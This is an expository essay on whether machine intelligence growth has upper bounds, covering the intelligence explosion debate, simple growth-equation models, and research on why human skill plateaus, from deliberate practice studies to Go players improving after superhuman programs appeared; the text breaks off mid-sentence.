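# Upper bounds on the growth of intelligence

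## What would an upper bound on the growth of intelligence be?

An intelligence explosion is rapidly escalating growth in machine capability, caused by machines designing better machines. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea its name and its best-known argument. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have disputed it since, and much of the dispute is about limits. An upper bound on the growth of intelligence could be a level of capability that no machine can pass, a speed of improvement that no process can exceed, or a steady decline in the improvement that each further effort produces. These bounds have different consequences, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

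### Good's argument and the premise under it

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected the first such machine by 2000 and thought people would never need to invent anything else after it.

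The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out the steps in *The Singularity*. Suppose people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are. It will also be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. People designed this first machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

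That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a series can rise at every step and still stay below a fixed level. *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), gives a simple example. If each generation improves by half as much as the one before (by 1/2 of the starting level, then 1/4, then 1/8), a machine can improve itself infinitely often and never exceed twice its original intelligence. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, had made much the same point against Chalmers. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that his argument already excludes this case, since it stipulates that each machine exceeds its maker by at least some fixed amount, δ. It does, but a defender of the argument must then show that a machine capable of the next full step always exists.

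Chalmers bases this on his proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 20% more intelligent than its maker could then design a successor 20% more intelligent than itself, and twenty such rounds would multiply intelligence by about 38.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley offered a parody that shows how much Good's argument depends on the proportionality thesis. A superteacher is someone whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher at every part of teaching. Training teachers is a part of teaching, so a superteacher could train better superteachers, and a "teaching explosion" should follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion. Chalmers doubts that we could train the first superteacher. He also doubts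 that proportionality holds for teaching, where the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns, and he leaves open whether machine design differs in the relevant way.

Chalmers did not claim to have proved the proportionality thesis. He wrote that his case may depend largely on it, and regretted that none of his commentators had concentrated on it. David Thorstad later did, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He objects that Chalmers's evidence comes from a single moment near the birth of computing, when the easy discoveries still lay ahead, and so cannot show whether proportionality holds over many rounds of improvement. The objection seems right, but it doesn't show that the thesis is false, so anyone who wants a bound on growth needs a separate argument for it.

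Researchers now usually use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the process Good described, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly. He applies it whether a system rewrites its own files or builds an entirely new system, whether people still do nearly all the work or none of it, and even when the gains soon fizzle out. In this sense some recursive self-improvement has already happened, since AI systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices and have helped to write the code of later systems. Whether it can go on without limit is a separate question. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) also distinguishes "recursively self-improving" from "unboundedly self-improving", and finds that a system's revision of itself supports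 only the first description.

### Ceilings, caps on speed, and shrinking returns

A ceiling is a level of capability that nothing can pass. Ord describes several, at very different levels. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game if the odds were against it, and might meet chaotic systems it could not predict. Limited resources could impose a lower ceiling, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars and expansion beyond it would be slow. The best possible silicon chip may fall far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far below what some other design could achieve on the same hardware. Training data may lack the information that certain skills require. An intelligence explosion could also stall before reaching any of these limits because of a defect in the machine that started it.

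Several of these ceilings, such as the limit of silicon, would lift if engineers changed their methods. Anyone who argues for a ceiling therefore has to state what they are holding fixed. They also have to estimate the ceiling's height, since one a million times above human capability would leave room for everything Good had in mind. A ceiling would refute Chalmers outright only if it were below the superintelligence he argues for, a system roughly as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

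A cap on the rate of growth limits how fast a system can improve, but not the level it can eventually reach. In Thorstad's example from computing, if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like and the remaining tenth not at all, the whole can run at most ten times faster. Ord thinks one round of improvement will probably always take some minimum time. Growth settles towards a straight line if the cap limits how much capability a system can add per year, and towards an exponential if it limits the percentage gain per year. Exponential growth can still be very fast, since a system that can at most double its capability each year can grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

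Returns can also shrink without ever reaching zero, and whether there is a ceiling then depends on how quickly they shrink. In Walsh's halving case, the gains add up to a finite total, so there is a ceiling. If successive rounds instead add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gains still approach zero, but their sum eventually exceeds any given number, so there is no ceiling. The sum passes 5 at the 83rd round and 10 only at the 12,367th, so someone watching the process might well believe that it had a ceiling.

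### A growth equation

A short equation makes these differences exact. Let A stand for a system's capability and dA/dt for the speed at which that capability rises. Then

dA/dt = kA^r

where k is a constant that sets the overall pace and r, the returns exponent, expresses how strongly present capability speeds up its own growth. Economists use similar formulas for the growth of knowledge, and Ord takes this one as the standard starting point for models of recursive self-improvement. With r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement. With r = 1/2, doubling A raises the speed by only about 41 per cent. With r = 0 capability makes no difference to the speed, and with a negative r the work gets harder faster than the worker gets better.

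When r is not 1, the solution is A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt, where A₀ is the starting value. When r = 1, the solution is the exponential A = A₀e^(kt). Every process in the table starts at A = 1 and has k = 1. The last row follows a different law, dA/dt = ke^(−A), under which each additional unit of capability makes further progress harder by a constant factor.

| Law | A at time t | t = 10 | t = 100 | Time for each doubling |
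|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 1/(1 − t) | diverged at t = 1 | – | half the previous one |
| r = 1 | e^t | about 22,000 | about 2.7 × 10^43 | constant |
| r = 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 36 | 2,601 | 1.4 times the previous one |
| r = 0 | 1 + t | 11 | 101 | twice the previous one |
| r = −1 | √(1 + 2t) | about 4.6 | about 14 | four times the previous one |
| e^(−A) | ln(e + t) | about 2.5 | about 4.6 | an ever larger multiple |

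The rest of the table follows from the last column. With r = 2, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. This is hyperbolic growth, and it happens whenever r is above 1. With r = 1, the doublings come at equal intervals. With r below 1, they come further and further apart, although A never stops rising.

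The law with e^(−A) gives logarithmic growth, so each further unit of capability takes e (about 2.7) times as long as the one before. A reaches only 2.5 at t = 10, partly because its initial speed is 0.37, while the other processes start at 1. If we choose k so that it starts at the same speed as the others, A reaches 3.4, which hardly changes the comparison.

No value of r in this equation produces a ceiling. Even with r = −999, A rises forever, though extremely slowly. Ord points out that this is a by-product of the power-law form (one quantity varying as a fixed power of another), not a discovery about the world. Adding a term that grows until it cancels the progress produces a ceiling, as in the logistic equation dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, which levels off at A = K. If K = 1,000, and A starts at 1 with k = 1 as before, the logistic curve is at 19.7 when t = 3 and the pure exponential is at 20.1,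 so the two are hard to tell apart. By t = 10 the logistic curve has reached 957 and has almost finished growing, so a proof that a ceiling exists is no evidence that growth towards it is slow. Slow growth is also no evidence of a ceiling, since the process with r = −1 has none and needs about 458,000 units of time to reach 957.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite on a certain date, as the model predicts at r = 2; the usual view is that the model fits for a while and then fails. Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model that predicted an infinite world population by 2026. Population growth was hyperbolic, or close to it, for much of the century, and then it slowed. Demographers now project that the population will level off at around 11 billion. Growth of this kind always meets some bound, so the important question is how high it gets before then.

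Authors also differ over which values of r count as an "explosion". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising as technology improves, which means r greater than 1 in the equation above. Walsh requires only exponential growth. Thorstad observes that most authors have meant hyperbolic growth, while the proportionality thesis, with rounds of equal length, yields only exponential growth. A bound that held r to exactly 1 would therefore rule out some versions of the hypothesis but not others. It would also not limit k, which can matter more in practice. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years, while one that doubles every decade takes a century to grow as much.

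### What A measures

All this treats intelligence as a number, but people don't agree on a scale for it. Here A loosely means the capability to do intellectual work, including improving AI. Chalmers assumes that some measure of intelligence exists and that it is independent of speed, so a machine that thinks the same thoughts faster does not count as more intelligent. A machine at the upper bound of intelligence could therefore still get faster. Chalmers imagines a machine that achieves in a second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in years, and many people would call it superintelligent whatever its measured intelligence.

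Ord finds two further difficulties. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is. Some look at the range of tasks a system can perform, while the AI researcher François Chollet looks at how efficiently it acquires new abilities. Even if they could rank every system, they would not know what numbers to assign to the ranks. Walsh points out that growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on the logarithm of that scale. Several recent models avoid the problem by letting A stand for computational efficiency, the amount of AI labour a given amount of computing power yields. Ord objects that these models then describe an explosion of labour. Having more workers of the same quality may or may not be equivalent to having a better mind.

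### Four premises that stand apart

There are four independent arguments for slow or bounded growth. The most familiar is based on the observation that many people practise a skill for decades but stop improving early on. If the cause is learning itself, learning machines may level off too, even if the universe sets no limit on intelligence. The inference to machines is much weaker if the cause is boredom or ageing brains.

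Walsh's main objection is that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve at it. If he is right, A could be very large and dA/dt still small, even when A is far below any upper bound. This objection is to the feedback itself, so it would hold even if human experts never reached a plateau.

The arguments from compression and information concern what a system can extract from the data it has. A program that looks for regularities finds the large ones early, then makes smaller and smaller gains until it reaches a limit set by the data. How much this limits a machine depends on whether it can collect more data. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes an impossibility result for language models that train on their own output, but the result does not apply when the models keep receiving outside signal.

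Physics sets the most secure upper bound on intelligence, but perhaps the least useful one. Chalmers accepts that relativity and quantum mechanics rule out unending growth, but thinks human minds are unlikely to be anywhere near the limit those laws set. Walsh agrees that we have no reason to think we are close to the limit, but sees little reason to assume it is far above us either. In 2016 he expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and thought only runaway growth was improbable.

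## Why do most people stop improving at what they do?

Most people improve quickly at a new job or sport, then more slowly, and eventually stop improving, though they may keep at it for another thirty years. The psychologist Anders Ericsson (2006), in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, describes this pattern in the professions. Newcomers reach an acceptable standard within months and can often work independently after some years. Most then stay at an average level for the rest of their careers, while a few reach the top of their field. Whether this pattern is relevant to learning machines depends on why people stop improving.

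In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Francis Galton, who pioneered the study of inherited ability, argued that a learner's daily gains shrink and finally vanish at a maximum set by innate capacities. Ericsson believed that most people stop well short of any such maximum because they no longer attempt anything harder. According to the online essay *Leveling Up Or Leveling Off?*, he claimed that people practise a skill until they can perform it adequately for their purposes.

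### The power law of practice

Gains shrink even for learners who keep trying. Psychologists have long described the pattern with the power law of practice,

T = bN^(−c)

where T is the time a task takes after N trials, b is the time it takes at first, and c expresses how fast the learner speeds up. Suppose b is 10 seconds and c is 0.3. The task then takes about 5 seconds after 10 trials, 2.5 after 100 and 1.3 after 1,000. For each halving, the learner has to multiply the total number of trials by ten. Someone who does 100 trials a day gets down to 1.3 seconds on the tenth day, but needs until the hundredth day to halve that. After a year, another week of practice cuts the time by about 0.6 per cent, which ordinary day-to-day variation would hide. A learner can therefore seem to have stopped while still following the same law as on the first day.

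If we measure capability A by speed, 1/T, this law is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, where t is the amount of practice instead of time and r = 1 − 1/c, or about −2.3 in the example. Speed therefore rises very slowly but without limit. Nobody can do a task in no time, so psychologists often add a constant for the shortest possible time, which makes the curve level off at that time.

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that the power law describes averages and not people. They found that an exponential curve fits individual learners better:

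T = a + be^(−αN)

Here a is the shortest time the learner can reach, b is the excess time that practice can remove, and α is the rate of learning. Each trial removes the same fraction of the remaining excess. If a is 1 second, b is 9 seconds and the excess halves every ten trials, the task takes 5.5 seconds after 10 trials and 1.3 seconds after 50. After 100 trials the learner is within a hundredth of a second of the limit, whereas the power-law learner will still halve its remaining time by trial 1,000.

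Averaging across people can turn exponential learning curves into something like a power law. Suppose two learners each start 8 seconds above their limit. One halves the excess every 10 trials and the other every 100. Over the first ten trials their average excess falls by 28 per cent, mostly because of the fast learner. By trial 100 the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, so over the next ten trials the average falls by only 7 per cent. The average makes learning appear to have slowed, although neither learner's rate has changed.

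The argument about the formula matters because the two laws explain the flattening differently. Under the power law, learning itself slows down, while under the exponential law it continues at the same proportional rate but has less left to improve. If a curve levels off at a, though, we can't tell from the curve what set a. It could be the nervous system or the method the learner happens to use.

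Neither law allows for a learner who stops improving and then starts again. Both assume that learners speed up at a steadily decreasing rate, but Evans, Brown and colleagues (2023) point out in *Refining the Law of Practice* that there are sometimes clear exceptions. When they compared the candidate laws across many kinds of task, a "delayed exponential" law, in which a slow start precedes exponential improvement, did best on most of them.

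### Plateaus, dips and leaps

The best-known exceptions come from telegraphy. In the 1890s William Bryan and Noble Harter studied people learning to receive Morse code and found plateaus, long periods in which a learner seemed unable to improve. With enough effort, learners could reorganise the skill and start improving again. Bryan and Harter thought that learners had to recognise letters automatically before they could attend to words, and recognise words automatically before they could attend to phrases. On this view, a learner can be making progress during a plateau even though it doesn't yet show in their performance.

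Chase and Ericsson, psychologists who studied memory in skilled people, cite Bryan and Harter's finding that expert telegraphers could lag 15 to 20 words behind the incoming signal. That seems to exceed the normal limits of short-term memory, so the experts must have found some way around them.

Later work suggests that the Morse plateaus were not inevitable. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) cites a 1958 study in which Keller showed that learners could avoid them with better training. It also reports that very experienced operators improved dramatically when a promotion depended on it, so they had apparently lacked a reason to improve before.

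In *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, Gray and Lindstedt (2017) examine what happens when a plateau ends. They suggest that people who try a new method often get worse before they get better, so a dip in performance may show when someone is inventing a method, and a leap may follow. They reanalysed two classic studies of individual performers and found this pattern. For a third study, they used changepoint analysis, a statistical method for finding when the pattern in a series of measurements changes.

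Averages conceal how individuals improve. When Destefano and Gray plotted the progress of nine people playing *Space Fortress*, a video game used in research on skill, the average curve matched none of the individual curves, which had plateaus, dips and leaps. Destefano and Gray accept that stress, motivation or the time of day could cause some of this irregularity, but they think researchers are wrong to dismiss it as noise, especially in people near the limits of expertise.

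If performance dips when people switch to a better method, they have a reason to keep their old one. A typist who changes to a better technique will be slower for a while, and an employer may not tolerate that. The typist can then stay at the same speed for years without having reached the limit of their ability.

Psychologists distinguish a plateau, where improvement has temporarily stopped, from an asymptote, the final level that further practice approaches but never passes. *Towards Precise Measures of Individual Performance in Complex Tasks* warns that researchers can mistake one for the other when people are using a poor method. One remedy is to compare people's performance with the best possible performance, when that is known. The paper cites a 2017 study by Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who did this for chess endgames, where the optimal moves are known. Players were more likely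 to blunder when few of the many available moves were good, and this held even for very strong players, with ratings above 2300. Those players still fell short of optimal play, though it is harder to say whether they had reached their own limits.

### How a skill becomes automatic

Ericsson's explanation of the plateau begins with Paul Fitts and Michael Posner's standard 1967 account of how people acquire skills. Someone learning to drive, for example, first has to work out what the task demands and concentrates on avoiding gross mistakes. With more experience, noticeable mistakes become rare, the driving becomes smoother, and the learner can relax a little. People often reach an acceptable level in an everyday skill like this in less than 50 hours. The skill then becomes automatic, meaning the driver can carry it out smoothly with very little effort.

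Ericsson thinks improvement stops at this point because automatic performance is hard to change deliberately. The driver no longer controls the separate movements, so he can't easily adjust them. He also has little reason to try, since nothing is obviously going wrong.

Paid work makes this worse. Ericsson and his co-authors point out that mistakes and missed deadlines are expensive, so people rely on methods they trust and don't experiment. Experienced users of a computer program, for instance, tend to keep to a small set of commands and never learn the more efficient ones.

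In Ericsson's account, experts keep their skills from becoming fully automatic. They set themselves tasks they can't yet do well, pay close attention to the results, and build increasingly detailed mental representations of what they are doing. These representations let them notice faults and change particular parts of their performance, so they keep learning as beginners do. When an expert stops trying to improve, the skill becomes automatic at the level it has reached.

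Some evidence supports the claim about control. When researchers ask musicians to play a piece and then repeat their performance exactly, experts vary much less between performances than less skilled players do. This shows that experts have more control, but not that keeping control made them experts.

Experts also can't be avoiding automaticity altogether. If Bryan and Harter were right, a telegrapher who still had to think about each letter could never have learned to follow phrases. Ericsson's account and theirs are compatible if experts let the lower parts of a skill become automatic and keep deliberate control of the part they are trying to improve. Automaticity would then stop improvement only in people who don't want to work on any further part.

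### Deliberate practice

Ericsson and colleagues defined "deliberate practice" as activities specially designed, usually by a teacher, to improve a person's current performance. The task should suit what the learner already knows and target a particular weakness. The learner has to concentrate, get immediate feedback, and repeat the same or similar tasks.

Most of what people do in their field doesn't meet this description. A baseball batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, and only one or two of those may test a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the same batter can get several hundred attempts and work on that weakness systematically. A game is also a bad time to experiment, because the team needs the batter's best performance.

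The authors assume that performance rises with the total time a person spends in deliberate practice, which they call the "monotonic benefits assumption". The benefits can still be limited, since the exponential curve above also rises with every trial but has a ceiling. However, the assumption does exclude a point beyond which more deliberate practice makes no difference at all.

If practice always helps, something must limit how much of it people do. "The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance" names three constraints, the first of which is resources. Learners need time, energy, teachers and equipment, and children depend on others for most of these. One estimate from the 1980s found that the parents of a national-level American swimmer spent more than $5,000 a year. When the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom interviewed the families of top performers,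 he found that only one child in each family was considered special, which the paper interprets as a sign of how limited a family's resources are.

Effort is also limited. Studies that compared practice sessions of one to eight hours a day found smaller benefits beyond two hours and essentially none beyond four. Famous novelists tend to write for about four hours in the morning and rest for the remainder of the day. This limit doesn't seem to be simply a loss of ability. In some early experiments, people did mental multiplication for 12 hours a day over several days, and researchers had very little success showing that performance declined. But the subjects came to dislike the work so strongly that continuing beyond four days seemed almost impossible.

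Motivation is the most important constraint for the argument about plateaus. Ericsson and colleagues claim that deliberate practice is not enjoyable in itself and that people do it only for the results. Athletes, for example, train much less out of season, which suggests that they don't enjoy training for its own sake. Elite adolescent performers who stopped competing often remained active in their field but virtually stopped practising.

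### The Berlin violinists

To test these ideas, Ericsson and colleagues studied violinists at the Music Academy of West Berlin. The academy's professors nominated students who might become international soloists, and ten of them formed the "best" group. The researchers chose ten "good" violinists from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and whose students would probably become teachers. They matched the groups by age and sex. The violinists were 23 years old on average and had started to practise at about eight.

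Each violinist estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since they began. They also kept a diary for a week in 15-minute intervals, and rated 22 musical and everyday activities from 0 to 10 for effort, enjoyment and relevance to their playing. The researchers concentrated on solitary practice because 27 of the 30 violinists gave it the highest rating for relevance, and because violinists can decide how much of it to do.

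| Group | Hours of practice alone by age 18 | Hours of practice alone in the diary week |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | about 24 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | about 24 |
| Future music teachers | 3,420 | about 9 |

Ten middle-aged members of two leading Berlin orchestras estimated that they had practiced for an average of 7,336 hours by age 18, almost the same as the best students' total. The diaries also fit an effort constraint. Practice sessions lasted 80 minutes on average, and the two stronger groups slept about five more hours a week than the future teachers, partly in afternoon naps.

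The best and the good violinists practised for equally long during the diary week, so they differ in the practice they remembered from childhood and adolescence. Those memories may be inaccurate. The violinists' estimates of their current weekly practice were about five hours higher than their diaries later showed. The exaggeration was similar in all three groups, which makes it less likely to have produced the ranking.

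A more serious problem is that quick improvement may itself lead to more practice, because children who improve quickly may receive more praise and get better teachers. Ericsson and colleagues acknowledge that the most talented people might also practise the most, and that they did not design their studies to address this. Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, attribute less of the difference between performers to practice than their account would suggest.

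The violinists' ratings also only partly support the claim about enjoyment. They rated solitary practice 7.2 out of 10 for pleasure, below playing alone for fun (8.3) or leisure (8.9), but slightly above sport (7.1) and above the average for all activities (6.5). Household chores scored 3.6. These were committed musicians, and people who disliked practice had probably given up the violin long before. Still, the people in the study who practised for a living or hoped to didn't find it especially unpleasant.

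### Motivation, method or capacity?

To test whether a plateau is due to a lack of motivation, researchers would give people who stopped improving long ago a strong reason to improve, and change nothing else. If these people had already reached the limit of their capacity, they should not improve.

The nearest thing to this experiment is a study of typesetters by Harry Kitson, which Ericsson and colleagues describe. The typesetters had about ten years of experience. When their employer introduced a bonus for higher output, they improved gradually by 58 to 97 per cent over 20 weeks. Twenty weeks add only about 4 per cent to ten years of practice, which would make a worker about 1 per cent faster under a power law with c = 0.3. The typesetters had clearly been working far below what they could do, rather than moving along a slow learning curve towards their limit.

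It is less clear how much the typesetters learned, because people can work faster without becoming more skilled. The psychologist Edward Thorndike observed in 1921 that adults, including clerks who add figures every day, add much more slowly than they can at their best. They could speed up at once by trying harder. The typesetters improved gradually, which looks more like learning, but harder work or better habits at the bench could have produced part of the improvement. A comparison group without a bonus, and a test after the bonus had ended, would help to separate these explanations.

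Experiments on memory show that motivation may not be enough. Chase and Ericsson trained people to repeat strings of digits they had just heard. One subject went from 7 digits to more than 80 over two years of practice, even though most people can manage only about seven, which looks like a limit on capacity. Another kept rehearsing the digits and hardly improved. The successful subjects connected the digits to things they already knew, and the one who improved most also found an efficient way to retrieve them. So a person who is willing to practise and has the capacity to do far better can still stop improving because they lack a method.

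Chase and Ericsson's trained subject seems more likely to have learned to store digits in long-term memory than to have expanded the capacity of short-term memory. Experts' exceptional memory generally disappears when researchers give them material from outside their field or rearrange familiar material at random. Overall performance can therefore improve even if one component of the skill has a fixed limit.

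Thorndike had already suggested that people fail to improve because they have too many other things to improve, don't know how to direct their practice, or don't care enough. Only the last is a lack of motivation in the ordinary sense. The first is a sensible decision about how to spend limited time, and a bonus might change it without making anyone care more about typesetting.

Forgetting could also cause a plateau, even in someone who keeps trying to improve. *Skills Plateau Because Of Decay And Interference*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, suggests that people level off because old knowledge fades and similar memories get confused. In its example, a bad doctor can remember five diseases before mixing up their symptoms, a good doctor ten, and a great doctor fifteen. All three could still learn Spanish, which is too different from medicine to interfere with it.

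Decay is hard to distinguish from a lack of motivation as the cause of a plateau. Suppose a doctor learns 10 new facts a month and forgets a tenth of what she knows each month. She will level off at 100 facts, when she forgets as many as she learns. If a bonus persuades her to learn 20 a month, she will level off at 200. An experimenter who saw only the improvement might conclude that laziness had caused the original plateau, although she had been learning steadily. If interference were the cause, extra study would soon stop helping, because the doctor would begin to confuse one disease with another. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to measure what people forget as well as what they achieve.

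The motivational account is hardest to test on experts. Ericsson says that some experts plateau because they gave up deliberate practice and let their skill become automatic. That may be true, but the explanation is circular if the only evidence that someone gave up is that they stopped improving. A fair test would record the amount and quality of people's practice over several years, measure their performance repeatedly, and look for people who stopped improving while they were still practising well. The Berlin study compared people of different standards at one point in their lives, so it could not show anyone reaching a plateau. Kitson's typesetters had reached one, but they had spent ten years setting type for a living, which is not the same as deliberate practice.

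## Is there an innate ceiling on human expertise?

Galton believed that innate limits apply to mental powers as they do to physical ones. He gave the example of a man who trains at jumping until he knows to the inch how far he can jump. For mental powers, he pointed to the mathematics examination at Cambridge, whose candidates had all studied for years. In one year the best candidate scored more than 7,500 marks, while the weakest to gain honours scored fewer than 300. Galton attributed the difference to natural ability.

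The marks show that people who train for the same examination can end up with very different marks, but not that any of the candidates had stopped improving or that a better tutor would not have helped. Ericsson's opposing view, that few people get near a fixed maximum, is also hard to test, because nobody can measure a person's maximum in advance. If someone passes their supposed limit, a follower of Galton can reply that the true limit was higher. Researchers have therefore looked at things they can measure, such as how closely performance follows practice and whether experts who have levelled off improve when they find a better method.

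### How much does practice explain?

The psychologists Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled 88 studies in a 2014 meta-analysis, *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*. Each study measured both how much people had practised and how well they performed. The meta-analysis reported the share of the variance in performance that practice explained, which is the square of the correlation between the two. If that share were 100 per cent, one could calculate a person's performance exactly from their hours of practice.

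| Domain | Share of variance explained by practice | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 0.51 |
| Music | 21% | 0.46 |
| Sports | 18% | 0.42 |
| Education | 4% | 0.20 |
| Professions | under 1% | under 0.10 |

Ericsson and Kyle Harwell objected in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019) that the meta-analysis counted any activity "interpretable as deliberate practice" instead of using the original definition. In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020), Ericsson argued that this let in activities such as attending lectures. A re-analysis of the studies closer to his definition, with a correction for unreliable measurement, raised the share to more than half.

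This objection is strongest for education and the professions, where much of what the studies counted as practice was probably nothing like a violinist's work on a difficult passage. In music, the two sides' estimates are close. Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues (2014), in *Facing facts about deliberate practice*, estimated that practice explains about a third of the variance in performance in both music and chess, and took this as evidence against Ericsson. Platz, Kopiez and colleagues (2014), in *The influence of deliberate practice on musical achievement*, pooled 13 studies of 788 people and found a corrected correlation of 0.61, or 37 per cent of the variance. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, a 2020 review of five meta-analyses, concludes that practice explains a sizeable share of the variance, but usually less than half.

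None of these percentages measures a ceiling. If every violinist in a sample had practised for exactly 7,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, although none of them could have played a concerto without it. The unexplained part includes measurement error, teaching quality and starting age as well as talent. Even the innate part might affect only how fast people learn. In the exponential law of practice, two learners can have different learning rates, α, but the same final level, a. The faster learner would be ahead for years, and hours of practice would not explain the difference in their performance.

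The violinist study did not fully replicate. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated it with a double-blind procedure, so that an interviewer's expectations could not influence what the violinists remembered. The best violinists had not practised more than the good ones, though both groups had practised much more than the least accomplished. The original study gives a correlation of 0.70 between practice and skill, while a meta-analysis of music studies gives 0.48. Practice therefore seems to separate serious players from the rest better than it separates the best from the very good. An innate difference could explain the gap between the best and the very good, but so could better teaching.

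### Early promise and adult performance

If people approached a fixed maximum at similar speeds, the best children would usually become the best adults. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 adult top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, chess players and composers. Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82 per cent never did so as seniors. Of those who did so as seniors, 72 per cent had not as juniors. Nearly 90 per cent of all these athletes competed internationally at only one of the two levels.

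Early success still strongly predicts adult success. Athletes who reach international junior championships are 49 times as likely as everyone else in their sport to reach the senior ones. But they make up less than 1 per cent of young athletes, so most senior internationals never reached a junior championship at that level.

Comparisons within the elite gave more surprising results. Chess players who had ranked in the world's top three had peak ratings 48 points higher, on average, than players who had ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 their ratings had been 62 points lower. This comparison involves only 24 players. World-class athletes had practised their main sport less than national-class athletes had, and other sports more, typically spending nine years of their youth on two other sports. Nobel laureates had made slower progress early in their careers than nominees who never won.

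Güllich and colleagues reject the idea that this is a statistical artefact. They argue that a narrow range of ability at the top would weaken a positive relation between early and later performance but not make it negative. Selection, however, might make it negative. Suppose a federation keeps its teenage stars in the squad even when they stop improving, but keeps slow starters only if they improve a great deal. The remaining slow starters will then perform better as adults than the early stars, even though starting slowly did not help them.

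The review offers three explanations, which have different implications for Galton's view. Children who try several disciplines may be more likely to find the one that suits their talents. Galton could have accepted this explanation. Varied practice may also make people better at learning, in which case the capacity to improve is partly acquired. Finally, specialists may burn out or get injured more often. Whichever is right, a learner's early progress is a poor guide to their final level. A teenager whose progress has slowed may be near a limit, but coaches who assume so will often be wrong.

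### Sixty-six years of professional Go

A more direct test would be to give better methods to experts who had levelled off despite strong motivation, and see whether they improved. Something like this happened to professional players of the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and by the end of 2017 players could study with superhuman programs of their own.

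*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how well professionals played Go before and after superhuman Go programs appeared. It covered more than 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each human move, a superhuman program called KataGo chose the move it rated best, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The human's move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance and the human's gave 52, the human's move scored 97.

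The quality of professional Go play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply. Go was a full-time career with prizes and strong rivals throughout this period, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the plateau. A more talented generation can't entirely explain the rise either, because the analysis adjusted for differences between players. People who had seemed to be at the limit of the game started making better decisions within a few years, without any change in their innate ability.

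Memorising the programs' moves without understanding them probably helped players in the opening, but it can't account for all of their improvement. Shin and colleagues found that the 60 per cent of human moves that didn't match KataGo's choice also got better. So did moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

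The same data suggest why the professionals had been stuck. Before the superhuman programs, the move that first departed from earlier games was on average about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, compared with only about 0.09 points afterwards. For decades, players who experimented usually lost a little and had good reason to stay with tradition. Shin and colleagues also noticed that the quality of the first ten moves rose and fell slightly during the 1980s. They speculate that players found better openings and then abandoned them because they couldn't tell how good the openings were.

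The study has no comparison group of players who never used the programs, it judged quality with a program similar to the ones players were learning from, and it covers only the early part of the game. However, Shin and colleagues note that other researchers have confirmed the improvement. One of those groups has since concluded that AI advances knowledge while reducing diversity (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *The dual edges of AI*). If everyone now learns from the same programs, they may all level off together again.

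Professional players could therefore learn to play above the old plateau, but it may have been close to the limit of what they could discover without help, given how many of them there were and how they studied. This distinction matters for machines because a machine already ahead of everyone would have nobody to learn from.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

People can also learn ideas that researchers extract from a machine. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. They compared its internal activity along the line of play it preferred with its activity along worse lines, and searched for a consistent difference that might represent an idea behind the choice. They kept the ideas that another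 program could learn and that seemed absent from human games.

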